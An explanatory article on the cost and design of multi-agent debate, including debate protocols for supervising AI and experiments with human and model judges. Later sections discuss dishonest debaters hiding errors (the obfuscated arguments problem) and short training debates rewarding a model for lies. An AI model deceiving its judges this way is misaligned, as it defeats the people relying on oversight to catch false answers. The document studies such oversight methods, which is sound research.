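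The survival rate also identifies correct debaters better than opening confidence does. When only one of the six debaters began with the right answer, the debater with the highest survival rate was correct 47 to 49% of the time, 15 to 22 percentage points better than the best confidence signal. Jiang and colleagues point out that a debater that sticks to a wrong answer can still score well, especially if its opponents argue badly.

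### Keeping the messages that disagree

Two debaters can reach the same answer through different reasoning, and a program that compares only final answers would drop one of their messages. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose which messages to keep. After each round, the model reads all the messages and the majority answer, then lists by number the debaters whose messages differ most from one another and from the majority. The program passes on those messages word for word. It also gives every debater the majority answer and the uncertainty of each message's author.

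In one of their examples, two debaters answer 117 and one answers 124, which is correct. An ordinary debate stayed with 117, while the filtered debate moved to 124. These are average accuracies over six benchmarks for four debaters and two rounds:

| Model | Ordinary debate | Vote on opening answers | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.9% | 49.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3% | 61.4% | 64.0% |
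| Falcon3-7B | 72.2% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The filtered debate has the highest average for every model. Nguyen and colleagues report the better of the two rounds for each debating method, which gives debate some advantage over the vote. Choosing which messages to keep explains only part of the gain. On arithmetic with the smallest model, a filter that kept *similar* messages scored 68.0%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary debate and 74.7% for the full method. The added information about votes and uncertainty probably explains some of the rest.

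As a way to save tokens, the method is weak. With four debaters, the filter kept 68 to 94% of the messages, and with eight it kept 68 to 77%. The filter also has to read every message itself. If it keeps a share f of the messages from n debaters, it reduces total reading only when:

n(1 − f) > 1

With four debaters, filtering reduces the total amount of message reading only if the filter keeps less than 75% of the messages, which happened in one of four tests. With eight debaters, the limit is 87.5%, and all four tests stayed below it, for a net saving of roughly 10 to 20% of the message reading. The extra call made debates take 3 to 14% longer.

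A separate test supports passing messages on verbatim. When the filter copied out the chosen messages instead of listing their numbers, the smallest model's arithmetic accuracy fell from 74.7% to 57.0%, which is lower than with ordinary debate. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to inconsistent formatting and lost information. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell less, from 79.7% to 74.0%, and current frontier models would presumably copy text more reliably.

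### Capping message length

Halving the length of every message in the running example nearly halved the computation needed for a three-round debate, but that calculation assumed that shorter messages work as well as longer ones.

*Beyond Solo and Consistency* tested a blunt form of this on 100 hard mathematics problems. It measured how long each model's messages usually were, then cut off anything above a limit in the first two rounds. The last round had no limit, so each debater could still give a complete final answer. Costs are percentages of an uncapped full debate:

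| Messages cut short in rounds 1 and 2 | Full debate | Cost | Debate with trained pruning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 100% | 65.2% | 91.5% |
| Longest 5–15% | 60.7% | 90.3% | 63.0% | 84.5% |
| Longest 10–20% | 60.0% | 88.5% | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| Longest 25% | 58.8% | 85.9% | 57.0% | 80.8% |
| Longest 95% | 52.8% | 68.5% | 53.8% | 66.3% |

Cutting only the longest messages saved nearly a tenth of the full debate's cost, so a few very long messages must account for much of it. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. Stricter limits clearly reduced accuracy. A plain vote also scored 62.0% at 68.5% of the cost, so capping is hard to recommend here as a way to save money.

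Cutting off a debater's message removes the end, where the answer usually is. Asking the debater to write briefly lets it choose what to leave out, and would probably do less harm for the same number of tokens.

### Written summaries between rounds

Of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues classified in their July 2026 survey, 86.1% pass messages verbatim and 10.6% pass summaries. Their literature search ended in July 2025, so the shares may have changed since.

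Wu and colleagues compared the two with three debaters over five rounds. In one version, the debaters read the whole transcript. In another, a model condensed the transcript after each round, partly by extracting passages and partly by rewriting them. A third version turned the transcript into an image. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads both text and images:

| Questions | Full text | Input tokens | Summary | Input tokens | Image | Input tokens |
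|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.6% | 59,200 | 80.2% | 19,600 | 81.3% | 4,500 |
| MATH | 44.8% | 72,000 | 45.1% | 21,500 | 46.8% | 4,700 |
| GPQA | 32.6% | 75,900 | 33.8% | 22,500 | 34.8% | 4,900 |

Across four models, summarising the transcript cut input by about 70% and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.6 points. Wu and colleagues cut the full transcript short in round 5 because it exceeded the context window, so some or all of the accuracy gain may come from comparing summaries with an incomplete transcript. The token counts also leave out the computation needed to write the summaries.

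Running time was about 6% longer with summaries than with full text. This is plausible, because writing a summary is slow and the next round can't start until it is ready.

### The transcript as an image

To make the image version, a program draws the transcript as a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with labels for debaters and rounds. Two existing image-processing networks and a small trained adapter then turn the picture into 256 "vision tokens", which replace the transcript in the debater's input. Wu and colleagues trained the adapter by having the language model reproduce the original text from pictures of it.

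A whole debate uses about 3,800 vision tokens, or 256 for each of its 15 calls, so each call seems to contain one picture, however long the transcript is. By round 5, that picture would have to hold a transcript of about 7,900 tokens. At four characters per token, each character would get about 33 pixels, or roughly 4 by 8, which is barely legible.

Accuracy surprisingly rose under such heavy compression. Wu and colleagues suggest that the picture filters out repetition and differences in style. The debaters may instead have made little use of the transcript and improved because they mostly solved the problem again. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that revising alone worked better than reading other debaters' answers in all their tests. A control with a picture of an unrelated debate would help distinguish these explanations.

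Wu and colleagues also prove that several debaters with compressed transcripts can together recover what each has lost. The theorem assumes that each debater keeps the relevant information with a probability p above one half. With K debaters, the chance of success is at least:

1 − e^(−2K(p − ½)²)

For p = 0.8 and three debaters, this guarantees only 42%, and a 95% guarantee takes 17 debaters. The theorem also relies on different debaters losing different details. If they all read the same picture, a detail one debater can't read is likely to be illegible to the others too.

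The reported speed is hard to assess. The image version took about 44% as long as full text in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and the summary version about 106% as long. Separate measurements would normally vary more, so most of the reported times may have been calculated from a single ratio rather than measured.

Only a developer who controls the model can add an adapter. Without one, Qwen's own image encoder scored 46.9% on MATH, almost the same as with the adapter. It used 20,500 vision tokens, about as many input tokens as the written summaries, and did not require writing any summaries.

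### When a summary pays for itself

Someone has to read the transcript and write the summary before anyone can save by reading it. Suppose the transcript has T tokens and the summary s, and an output token costs w times as much as an input token. Without caching, the summary pays for itself after k later readings if:

k(T − s) > T + ws

If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, summarising a 2,000-token transcript in 200 tokens costs as much as 2,000 + 5 × 200 = 3,000 input tokens. Each time a model then reads the summary instead of the transcript, it saves 1,800 input tokens, so the summary saves money overall once it has been read twice.

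A less compact summary needs many more readings to produce a net saving. A 1,000-token summary would add 7,000 to the total and save 1,000 per reading, so it would produce a net saving only from the eighth reading. Private reasoning also delays the saving. If the summariser reasons for 3,000 tokens before writing a 200-token summary, the net saving starts only at the eleventh reading.

Caching changes the result because the full transcript becomes cheap to reread. Suppose the provider has already cached the transcript and charges a tenth of the normal price for it. These costs are in input tokens at the full price:

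| Situation | Making the summary | Rereading the transcript | Reading the summary | Summary pays from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 3,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 2nd reading |
| Only the transcript cached | 1,200 | 200 | 200 | Never |
| Summary also cached after its first reading | 1,200 | 200 | 200, then 20 | 8th reading |

If only the transcript is cached, reading the 200-token summary costs exactly as much as reading the 2,000-token transcript, so the summary never recovers its cost. Cached tokens are now cheaper than this example assumes. In December 2026, OpenAI and Google charged a twentieth of the input price for them, so a cached summary recovers its cost by the fifteenth reading. Anthropic charged a fortieth, which delays that to the twenty-eighth.

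In the running example, the transcript reaches 2,000 tokens after round 2. In a three-round debate, the two debaters and the judge each read it once more, for three readings in total. Without caching, a summary is therefore worthwhile, but it saves less than the cost of one single pass, out of a total of 9.7. A six-round debate has nine such readings, which is just enough to justify a summary when cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, but not at current prices.

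This assumes that the whole transcript is already cached, but right after round 2, the 1,000 tokens from that round are not. If two debaters then start together, the new messages are charged at full price twice, whereas with a summariser this would happen only once. The summary then saves money from the fourth reading if cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, and from the sixth if it costs a twentieth. Starting one debater slightly after the other removes most of this advantage.

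### How shortening breaks the cache

Prefix caching works only up to the first changed token. *EfficientAgent* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has already processed 50,000 tokens and receives 1,000 more, so it only has to process the new 1,000. If a program shortens the whole input to 20,000 tokens but only the first 2,000 still match, the model has to process the other 18,000, which is 18 times as many even though the input is less than half as long.

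They measured the effect on coding agents, which resend their history with every call much as debaters do. The hit rate is the share of input that the cache could supply:

| Treatment of the history | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.5% |
| Written summary of earlier events | 92.2% |
| Only selected first and recent events kept | 60.9% |
| Some tool results masked | 50.8% |

Dropping or masking old text disrupted the cache far more than summarising it did. Each cut can change the start of the input, whereas a summary can stay in place for many calls while new text is added after it. All three methods still made the agents take longer per task, even though summarising kept most of the cache.

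Rewriting a single running summary after every debate round loses the cache each time. It is better to summarise a block of old rounds once, leave that summary unchanged, and add new messages after it. Later summaries can follow the same pattern, each covering only the rounds since the last one.

### Summarising before the judge decides

A model judge usually reads the transcript once, so a summary costs more than it saves if the summariser has the same token prices as the judge. In the example without caching, the summariser reads 3,000 input tokens to save the judge 1,800. The summary saves money only if several judges read it, or if the summariser's prices are less than 60% of the judge's.

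For human judges, however, a summary saves reading time. A 2,000-token transcript is about 1,500 words, which takes six minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A 200-token summary takes about 36 seconds to read and costs 2.4 cents to produce, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. For a long debate about a legal file, a summary could save hours.

The savings and accuracy figures for summaries come from debaters who read the summaries but could also solve the problem themselves. A judge who can't solve the problem relies much more on the transcript, so a summary that does no harm between rounds could still mislead the judge. A summary can't add information about the answer because it is computed from the transcript, but a judge who loses track of long arguments may make better use of a summary than of the full text.

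The choice of summariser matters because the summary determines which points the judge considers. If one debater writes it, that debater has an incentive to favour its own case. If the judge writes it, the judge still has to read the whole transcript. A separate model avoids both problems, but it has to judge which arguments matter. A weak model may miss the decisive one, while a strong model may have the same faults that the debate was meant to expose.

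A summary can keep both conclusions but omit the reason to prefer one. In the treasure chest problem, it might report that A answers 595, B answers 665, and they disagree about the emeralds, but the judge needs to know that B doubled the diamonds instead of the rubies. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, a summary that kept the passport objection but left out the reply that a passport can be expedited would make the case for Alaska look stronger than it is.

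A summary can easily lose concessions too. If B admits a mistake in round 2 but defends the same answer on other grounds in round 3, a summary of final positions would leave out the admission. Quotations matter most when the debaters have a document that the judge can't see, as in some of the tasks that Kenton and colleagues used. A program can check an exact quotation against the document but can't easily check a paraphrase.

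*GroupDebate* illustrates its method with an example that contains an error of this kind. The question asks which organ collects urine, and one debater argues that the kidneys produce urine but don't collect it. One group's summary gives the correct answer, the bladder, but adds that the debaters think the kidney "produces and collects urine". A judge who read only that summary would see a false reason alongside the correct answer, and might reject the answer.

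Summaries can also change the balance between the sides. Suppose debater A writes 1,500 tokens and debater B writes 500. If the summary gives each side 100 tokens, it compresses A's case fifteen-fold and B's five-fold, so A loses more detail. If it gives them 150 and 50, A keeps its advantage in length. Equal space would help if the judge tends to favour the longer argument, but it would be unfair to A if the extra length contained real evidence. The summariser may also favour the longer argument, and could then describe A's case more favourably in the same number of words. Setting an equal limit on the debaters' own messages addresses length more directly and lets each side choose its best points.

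A developer can test this with fairly little compute by keeping a set of finished debates on questions with known answers and running the judge on each one twice, once with the full transcript and once with the summary. The useful figures are accuracy and the share of verdicts that change. Both are needed because a summary that corrects ten verdicts and spoils ten others leaves accuracy unchanged. Running the test separately on debates where the correct side wrote less would show whether the summary reduces any preference the judge has for length.

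### Safeguards for the judge's summary

A developer can have each side approve the summary, keep the key passages verbatim, or let the judge open the full transcript. They cost very different amounts. In the example with a 2,000-token transcript and a 200-token summary, the extra costs in input tokens are roughly:

| Safeguard | Extra cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides check the summary | 4,600, or 1,000 with the transcript cached at a tenth | Missing replies and misstated arguments | Errors that neither side notices or wants to correct |
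| Passages copied verbatim by a program | 200 for four 50-token passages | Misquotation and garbled reasoning | A misleading choice of passages |
| Judge can open the full transcript | 400 on average, if the judge opens one in five | Any error the judge suspects | Errors that give no cause for suspicion |

Without caching, having both sides approve the summary takes more than twice as much compute as having the judge read the whole transcript, so it makes sense mainly for human judges. Each side should check the entire summary, not just its own half, because only A has a reason to point out that a concession by B is missing. The program should also limit corrections, for example to one short correction per side, or the debaters may start a new debate about the summary.

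Copying passages verbatim takes the least computation of the three methods. The summariser can list the numbers of the passages, as the filter in *Hear Both Sides* does with messages, and a program can insert the original text. This uses almost no output tokens and rules out copying errors. The summariser could still quote an objection without its reply, so the program could include the other side's next message after each quoted objection.

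Access to the full transcript helps only if the judge knows when to use it, and a fluent summary that leaves out the decisive step gives the judge no reason to look. Letting each debater point to one passage that the judge must read would partly solve this, because the debater harmed by an omission is the one most likely to notice it. Some forms of debate go further and let the judge decide after checking only a small part of the argument, but in those the debaters' challenges, rather than a summariser, determine which part the judge checks.

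## Turn limits and limited reading when debate supervises AI

If a judge checks only part of the argument, the debate can be far longer than anyone would want to read. A developer can trade off the debaters' computation, the number of turns and the amount the judge reads. With a human judge, the reading is by far the most expensive of these. In the running example, the debaters' calls in a three-round debate cost about 18 cents. Their six messages total about 2,250 words, which take nine minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At $30 an hour, the judge's time costs $4.50, roughly 25 times as much as the calls.

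### What a turn limit gives up

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out what extra turns can achieve. They replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins on question q if:

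there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = yes

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every", and the judge can settle harder problems:

| Statements in the debate | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| None | P (the judge can solve them alone) |
| 1 | NP (the judge can check a solution) |
| 2 | Σ₂P, the second level of the "polynomial hierarchy" |
| A fixed number n | ΣₙP, the nth level |
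| A number that grows polynomially with the question | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Debates with a fixed turn limit can't solve the problems in PSPACE that lie above the corresponding level of the polynomial hierarchy. Computer scientists generally believe that these problems make up a large part of PSPACE, though nobody has proved it.

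One of the paper's examples is counting primes. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, she is claiming 36,962 for the upper half, which actually has 36,960. Bob challenges the upper half, and Alice has to split that range in the same way. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. If the debate has to end after five halvings, they still disagree about a range of about 31,000 numbers, and the judge has to count the primes in it.

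Longer messages can make up for some of the missing turns. Alice could split the range into 1,000 parts at a time and reach a single number in two steps, but she would have to write 1,000 counts at each step, and the judge would have to check that they add up.

A turn limit does less harm if the debaters can say that it is too short. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the admission is justified. In a debate of 100 moves about who wins a board game, Alice can claim that the game will take too long to settle. Bob then tries to win quickly while Alice tries to delay him. Her claim stands unless Bob wins by move 100, which would show that the debate was long enough.

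They also ran a small experiment in which the number of turns did matter. Two agents see a handwritten digit and argue for different answers, one of them false. They take turns revealing one pixel each to a simple image classifier, which acts as the judge and sees nothing else. The percentages below show how often the judge was right when it saw random pixels, and how often the honest agent won the debate:

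| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar commits to one digit | Debate, liar doesn't commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Two more turns added 3.7 points when the lying debater had to name a digit in advance and 14.7 points when it could adapt its lie during the debate. Making debaters state their answers first adds almost no computation, and here it helped more than the extra turns.

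### Limiting the debaters' work

Debaters with unlimited computing power don't exist, and an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to answer a liar. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that limit both the honest debater's work and the number of human judgements. Their simplest version works like this:

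1. Debater A writes out every step of its argument.
2. Debater B names one step that it says is wrong, or accepts the argument.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If the argument takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not depend on T.

Suppose a model justifies a long contract in 10,000 steps of 50 tokens each. At the token prices used earlier, writing the argument costs $20 and having the other debater read it costs $4. A person would need about 25 hours to read all 375,000 words, but in the debate they have to judge only one step. The computation is expensive for a single answer, but it costs far less than 25 hours of a lawyer's time.

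This assumes that people agree on whether a step is right. When they don't, A has to predict how many would agree. In an example about caffeine and learning, A leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, raters look at the study, and A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters. About 70 raters would be enough to measure that share to within ten percentage points.

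The theorem needs far more precision than that, because small errors can add up over a long argument. It uses a number K, which limits how much the conclusion can shift when the individual judgements shift slightly. The number of human judgements grows with K², not with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. Even for K = 1, the constants in the printed protocol imply about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. People rarely try to keep the constants small in proofs of this kind, and the version the researchers checked by computer uses different ones.

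### Reading a few bits of the transcript

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate the judge can read and still decide correctly. They measure reading in bits and treat the argument as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations that each combine two earlier results. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob gives the number of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, then Alice's result for that operation and the two results that went into it. For a circuit with m operations, the judge reads at most:

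log₂ m + 3 bits

An argument of a million operations requires reading about 23 bits, and one of a trillion requires about 43, so making the argument a million times longer adds only 20 bits.

The same method works for any question that a debate of polynomial length can settle. The debaters debate as usual. Alice then writes out, step by step, the calculation the judge would have done to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in it. The judge checks that one step without reading the debate. The number of bits the judge reads therefore grows only with log n, where n is the length of the question. No protocol can do much better, because if the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

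The paper concludes that a question of a million bits needs only "around 20 queries", however hard the problem is. By its own formula, 20 is closer to the minimum, and a harder problem could take two or three times as many, which is still very little reading. But a person can't judge isolated bits and would need at least a few sentences of context for the disputed step.

Reading only the disputed step saves the judge time, as reading a summary does. But a summariser decides what to leave out, and the judge may never learn that something is missing. In a debate, Alice's full argument stays as she wrote it, and Bob, who wins by exposing an error, chooses the part that the judge reads. In the treasure chest problem, the debater who answers 665 has to write "emeralds = 2 × 175" somewhere. The opponent points to that line, and the judge only has to compare it with the sentence in the question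 that says there are twice as many emeralds as rubies.

The saving depends on Bob being able to find the error. The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether debates between real language models would need as little reading.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can exploit an opponent's limits by making an argument that contains an error neither of them can locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose spontaneously in early experiments with people. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to find out that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims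 is false, but to identify it he would have to factor the number, and there is no publicly known way to do that efficiently.

The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. That rules out arguments too long to write down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the debaters expand only part of the argument, and Bob no longer has to find the error:

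1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her answer into q subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities that the subclaims are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this for d levels, and a person judges the claim at the bottom.

Alice gains points when Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she named, and loses points when it is wrong in the opposite direction. If she has hidden one false subclaim among ten and neither debater can tell which it is, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't point to a probability that is far off, so she gains very few points by hiding the false subclaim.

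However, Bob can also cast doubt on a sound argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. She can lose with a correct argument that isn't stable. The researchers accept this because it makes the protocol reject some true answers but doesn't make it accept false ones. In July 2026 they corrected an error that an earlier definition of stability had caused in the main theorem.

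The guarantee takes a great deal of computation. Bob's work per debate grows in proportion to:

q × 2³ᵠ × n × d³ / η²

Here n is the length of the question and η is the extra reward that a dishonest Alice might collect. The factor q × 2³ᵠ is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so Alice must split her claims into very few parts. To make correct answers the best strategy on nearly all questions, η must also be smaller than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which adds a factor of more than ρ²ᵈ⁺². The formula describes one way of building Bob that is certain to work. A trained model might find good probabilities with much less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

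### Sampling the evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of stable arguments with a simpler method. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to the subclaims, in which case Alice loses, or picks one at random to examine further. They repeat this for d levels, and a person judges the last claim.

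Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some method, and that 66 of them do. If "most" is false, she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of the 66 at random would reveal a false claim at least 26% of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support it, misreporting a single paper would be enough to make "most" false, and a random check might reveal the error only 2% of the time.

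For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. He makes the total weight as small as possible, subject to one condition:

the weights in every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion add up to at least 1

The smallest possible total weight is the argument's "fractional block sensitivity". If it exceeds the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks subclaims at random in proportion to their weights, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. With 66 supporting papers weighted 1/17 each, the total is about 3.9.

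A lie at the top therefore survives one debate with a probability of at most 1 − 1/ρᵈ, and the debaters have to repeat the debate to catch it reliably. With 99 subclaims at each level and ρ = 4, the numbers are:

| Levels | Claims at the bottom of the full argument | Chance that one debate exposes the lie | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | at least 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | at least 1 in 16 | 47 |
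| 3 | 970,299 | at least 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | at least 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |

Each debate ends with one human judgement, so the last column is also the number of human judgements needed. That number is tiny compared with the size of the full argument, but not small in itself. During training, a developer might run only one debate per question, because a liar would still lose more often than an honest debater, but noise would make the difference hard to detect.

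Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if the judge and the second debater learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts on particular claims. The number of verdicts they need between them grows at least as fast as ρᵈ. This bound includes Bob's own predictions of human verdicts, so the 2023 protocol doesn't contradict it. In that protocol, a person may judge only one claim, but Bob has to go through the whole argument.

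The savings apply to arguments that pool many pieces of evidence. In a mathematical proof or a calculation, every step has to be right, so splitting it into two halves gives ρ = 2. The number of debates then doubles with each level, as the number of steps does, so sampling saves nothing.

The protocols compare as follows:

| Protocol | Debaters' work | Judge's work | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
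| Original debate | Unlimited | Reads the whole debate | Honest debater can find any flaw |
| Doubly-efficient | About T log T for T steps | Fixed number of judgements | Debaters can write out the full argument |
| Reading a few bits | Unlimited | About log n bits | Honest debater can find any flaw |
| Prover-estimator | Grows with 2³ᵠ | One judgement per debate | Stable argument with few subclaims per level |
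| Sampling the evidence | About ρᵈ log n debates | One judgement per debate | Stable argument |

The new protocol has two other advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each individual question, not just on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

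### Experiments with fewer turns

In tests with language models, extra turns have made almost no difference to the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found no significant change when they reduced their debates from three rounds to one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had already found the same on questions about long stories. In the running example, going from three rounds to one would reduce the compute from 9.7 single passes to 2.8.

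Kenton and colleagues also found that accuracy was about the same whether debaters wrote a single draft of each message or wrote four and sent the most persuasive. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so Khan and colleagues recommended running every question in both orders. Kenton and colleagues found that picking the order at random gave the same average accuracy with half as many debates. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict made no difference to accuracy or lowered it. With one round, one draft and one order, the debaters would write a twenty-fourth as much text. The tests changed one setting at a time, so making all the cuts together might still lower accuracy.

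*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measures how much better a debater does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. A score of 2 means the judge is always certain of the right answer, and 0 means honesty brings no advantage.

| Debate | Two turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters speak in turn | 1.387 | 1.366 |
| Debaters speak simultaneously | 1.383 | 1.423 |

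The judge alone scored 1.235. The scores for simultaneous debate correspond to the judge giving the right answer an average probability of 84.6% after two turns and 85.6% after four. This gain of one percentage point was measured on 100 school arithmetic questions, so it could easily be chance.

These results don't contradict the theory, because the questions hardly test it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that one good objection can expose most mistakes in school arithmetic. Extra turns should matter only for problems higher up the hierarchy. The debaters also had no training in debate, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to attack earlier claims. A better test would use trained debaters and questions in which the lie takes four or five exchanges to expose, like the prime-counting example.

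In Kenton and colleagues' tasks based on an article, every judge did best when it read the article itself, and measurably worse when it saw only a debate with quotations. When the judge is a model and the article is a few thousand words long, reading it also takes less compute than running a debate. Debate makes sense when the source is too long or too difficult for the judge.

### Experiments with human judges

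Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people one argument for each of two answers, but the arguments didn't make them more accurate. In a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round of counter-arguments. Judges who read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the counter-arguments and 72.2% after. Judges who saw only quotations from the story were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. In a pilot, the better judges typically spent 73 seconds on the first decision and another 56 on the second, so the extra round added about three quarters to the judging time without improving accuracy.

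Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got the opposite result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using questions from the same collection. Their debaters were also people, mostly members of a university debating team. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop, but each extra round took 0.05 points off the judge's score, about what a judge would gain by raising the probability they assigned to the right answer from 80% to 83%. For comparison, other judges questioned a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

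| Setting | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Information gained per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 bits |
| Human consultant | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 bits |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 bits |
| GPT-4 consultant | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 bits |

Human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so a judge can do well with very little of the source if skilled debaters choose what to quote. GPT-4's debates were longer but less useful. About a third of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate, and it rarely engaged with the other side's arguments. This may be another reason the number of rounds mattered so little in tests with models.

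The difference between the human studies probably has more to do with what the judges could read than with the debates' length or interactivity. Parrish and colleagues let their judges search the story for a few minutes and compared debate with that search alone. Michael and colleagues' judges couldn't open the story at all and began close to 50–50, so almost any honest evidence would help. The difference in length was small, an average of 2.7 rounds compared with two, and Khan and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions didn't improve accuracy, with human or model judges.

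Michael and colleagues give one reason not to cut debates too short. In a quarter of the debates that the judge got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. That is only about six debates, and the figure would mean more if compared with the share of correct verdicts that also came after one round. They suggest requiring at least one more round after the opening statements, and another whenever the judge changes sides. This adds little computation and guards against the most obvious way for a lie to go unchallenged.

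Their judges had no strong opinions about the stories, but people judging real disputes often do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate led to more accurate judgements in both groups, especially among people with mainstream views. It also raised the confidence of mainstream judges who stayed wrong by less than consultancy did (9.9% compared with 20.0%). The benefit of hearing both sides therefore seems to extend beyond neutral judges, but comparing debate with consultancy doesn't show how many rounds judges need.

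### Paying during training or at every question

A developer can use debate to train a model, to check its answers once it is in use, or both. Irving and colleagues designed debate for training, after which the model answers directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras would continue the debates while the model is in use, but without people. The system accepts one debater's answer unless the other points out a flaw, so each question still requires the debaters' computation.

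Suppose a developer trains a model with 100,000 three-round debates at 22 cents each, for a total of $22,000. Debating a live question costs about 19.5 cents more than a single pass. Training becomes cheaper than debating live questions once the model has answered about 110,000 of them, plus enough more to cover the cost of updating the model. A popular system reaches that number very quickly.

The human debates in Michael and colleagues' study ran to about 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading. At that length, people would need about 6,700 hours to judge 100,000 debates. If they judged 5% and a model trained on their verdicts judged the rest, they would need about 330 hours. Irving and colleagues expect such a model to need less training data than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. The developer can check the model by having a person judge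 some of the same debates.

The same approach works for multi-agent debate. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025) trains one model on the results of debates so that it can answer in a single pass. Users then get some of the benefit of debate without paying or waiting for one. The model may also learn the debaters' shared mistakes, because training on agreement would reward unanimous wrong answers as well as right ones.

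Turn limits are also more dangerous in training than in use. If training debates are always too short to expose a certain kind of lie, training rewards the model for telling it, and the model may keep telling it in every later conversation, with no opponent to object. A live debate that is too short to expose a lie gives only one user a wrong answer. Extra rounds also cost less in training, because the developer pays for them once. A developer with a limited budget could allow long debates in training and reserve short debates for live questions where a mistake would be serious.
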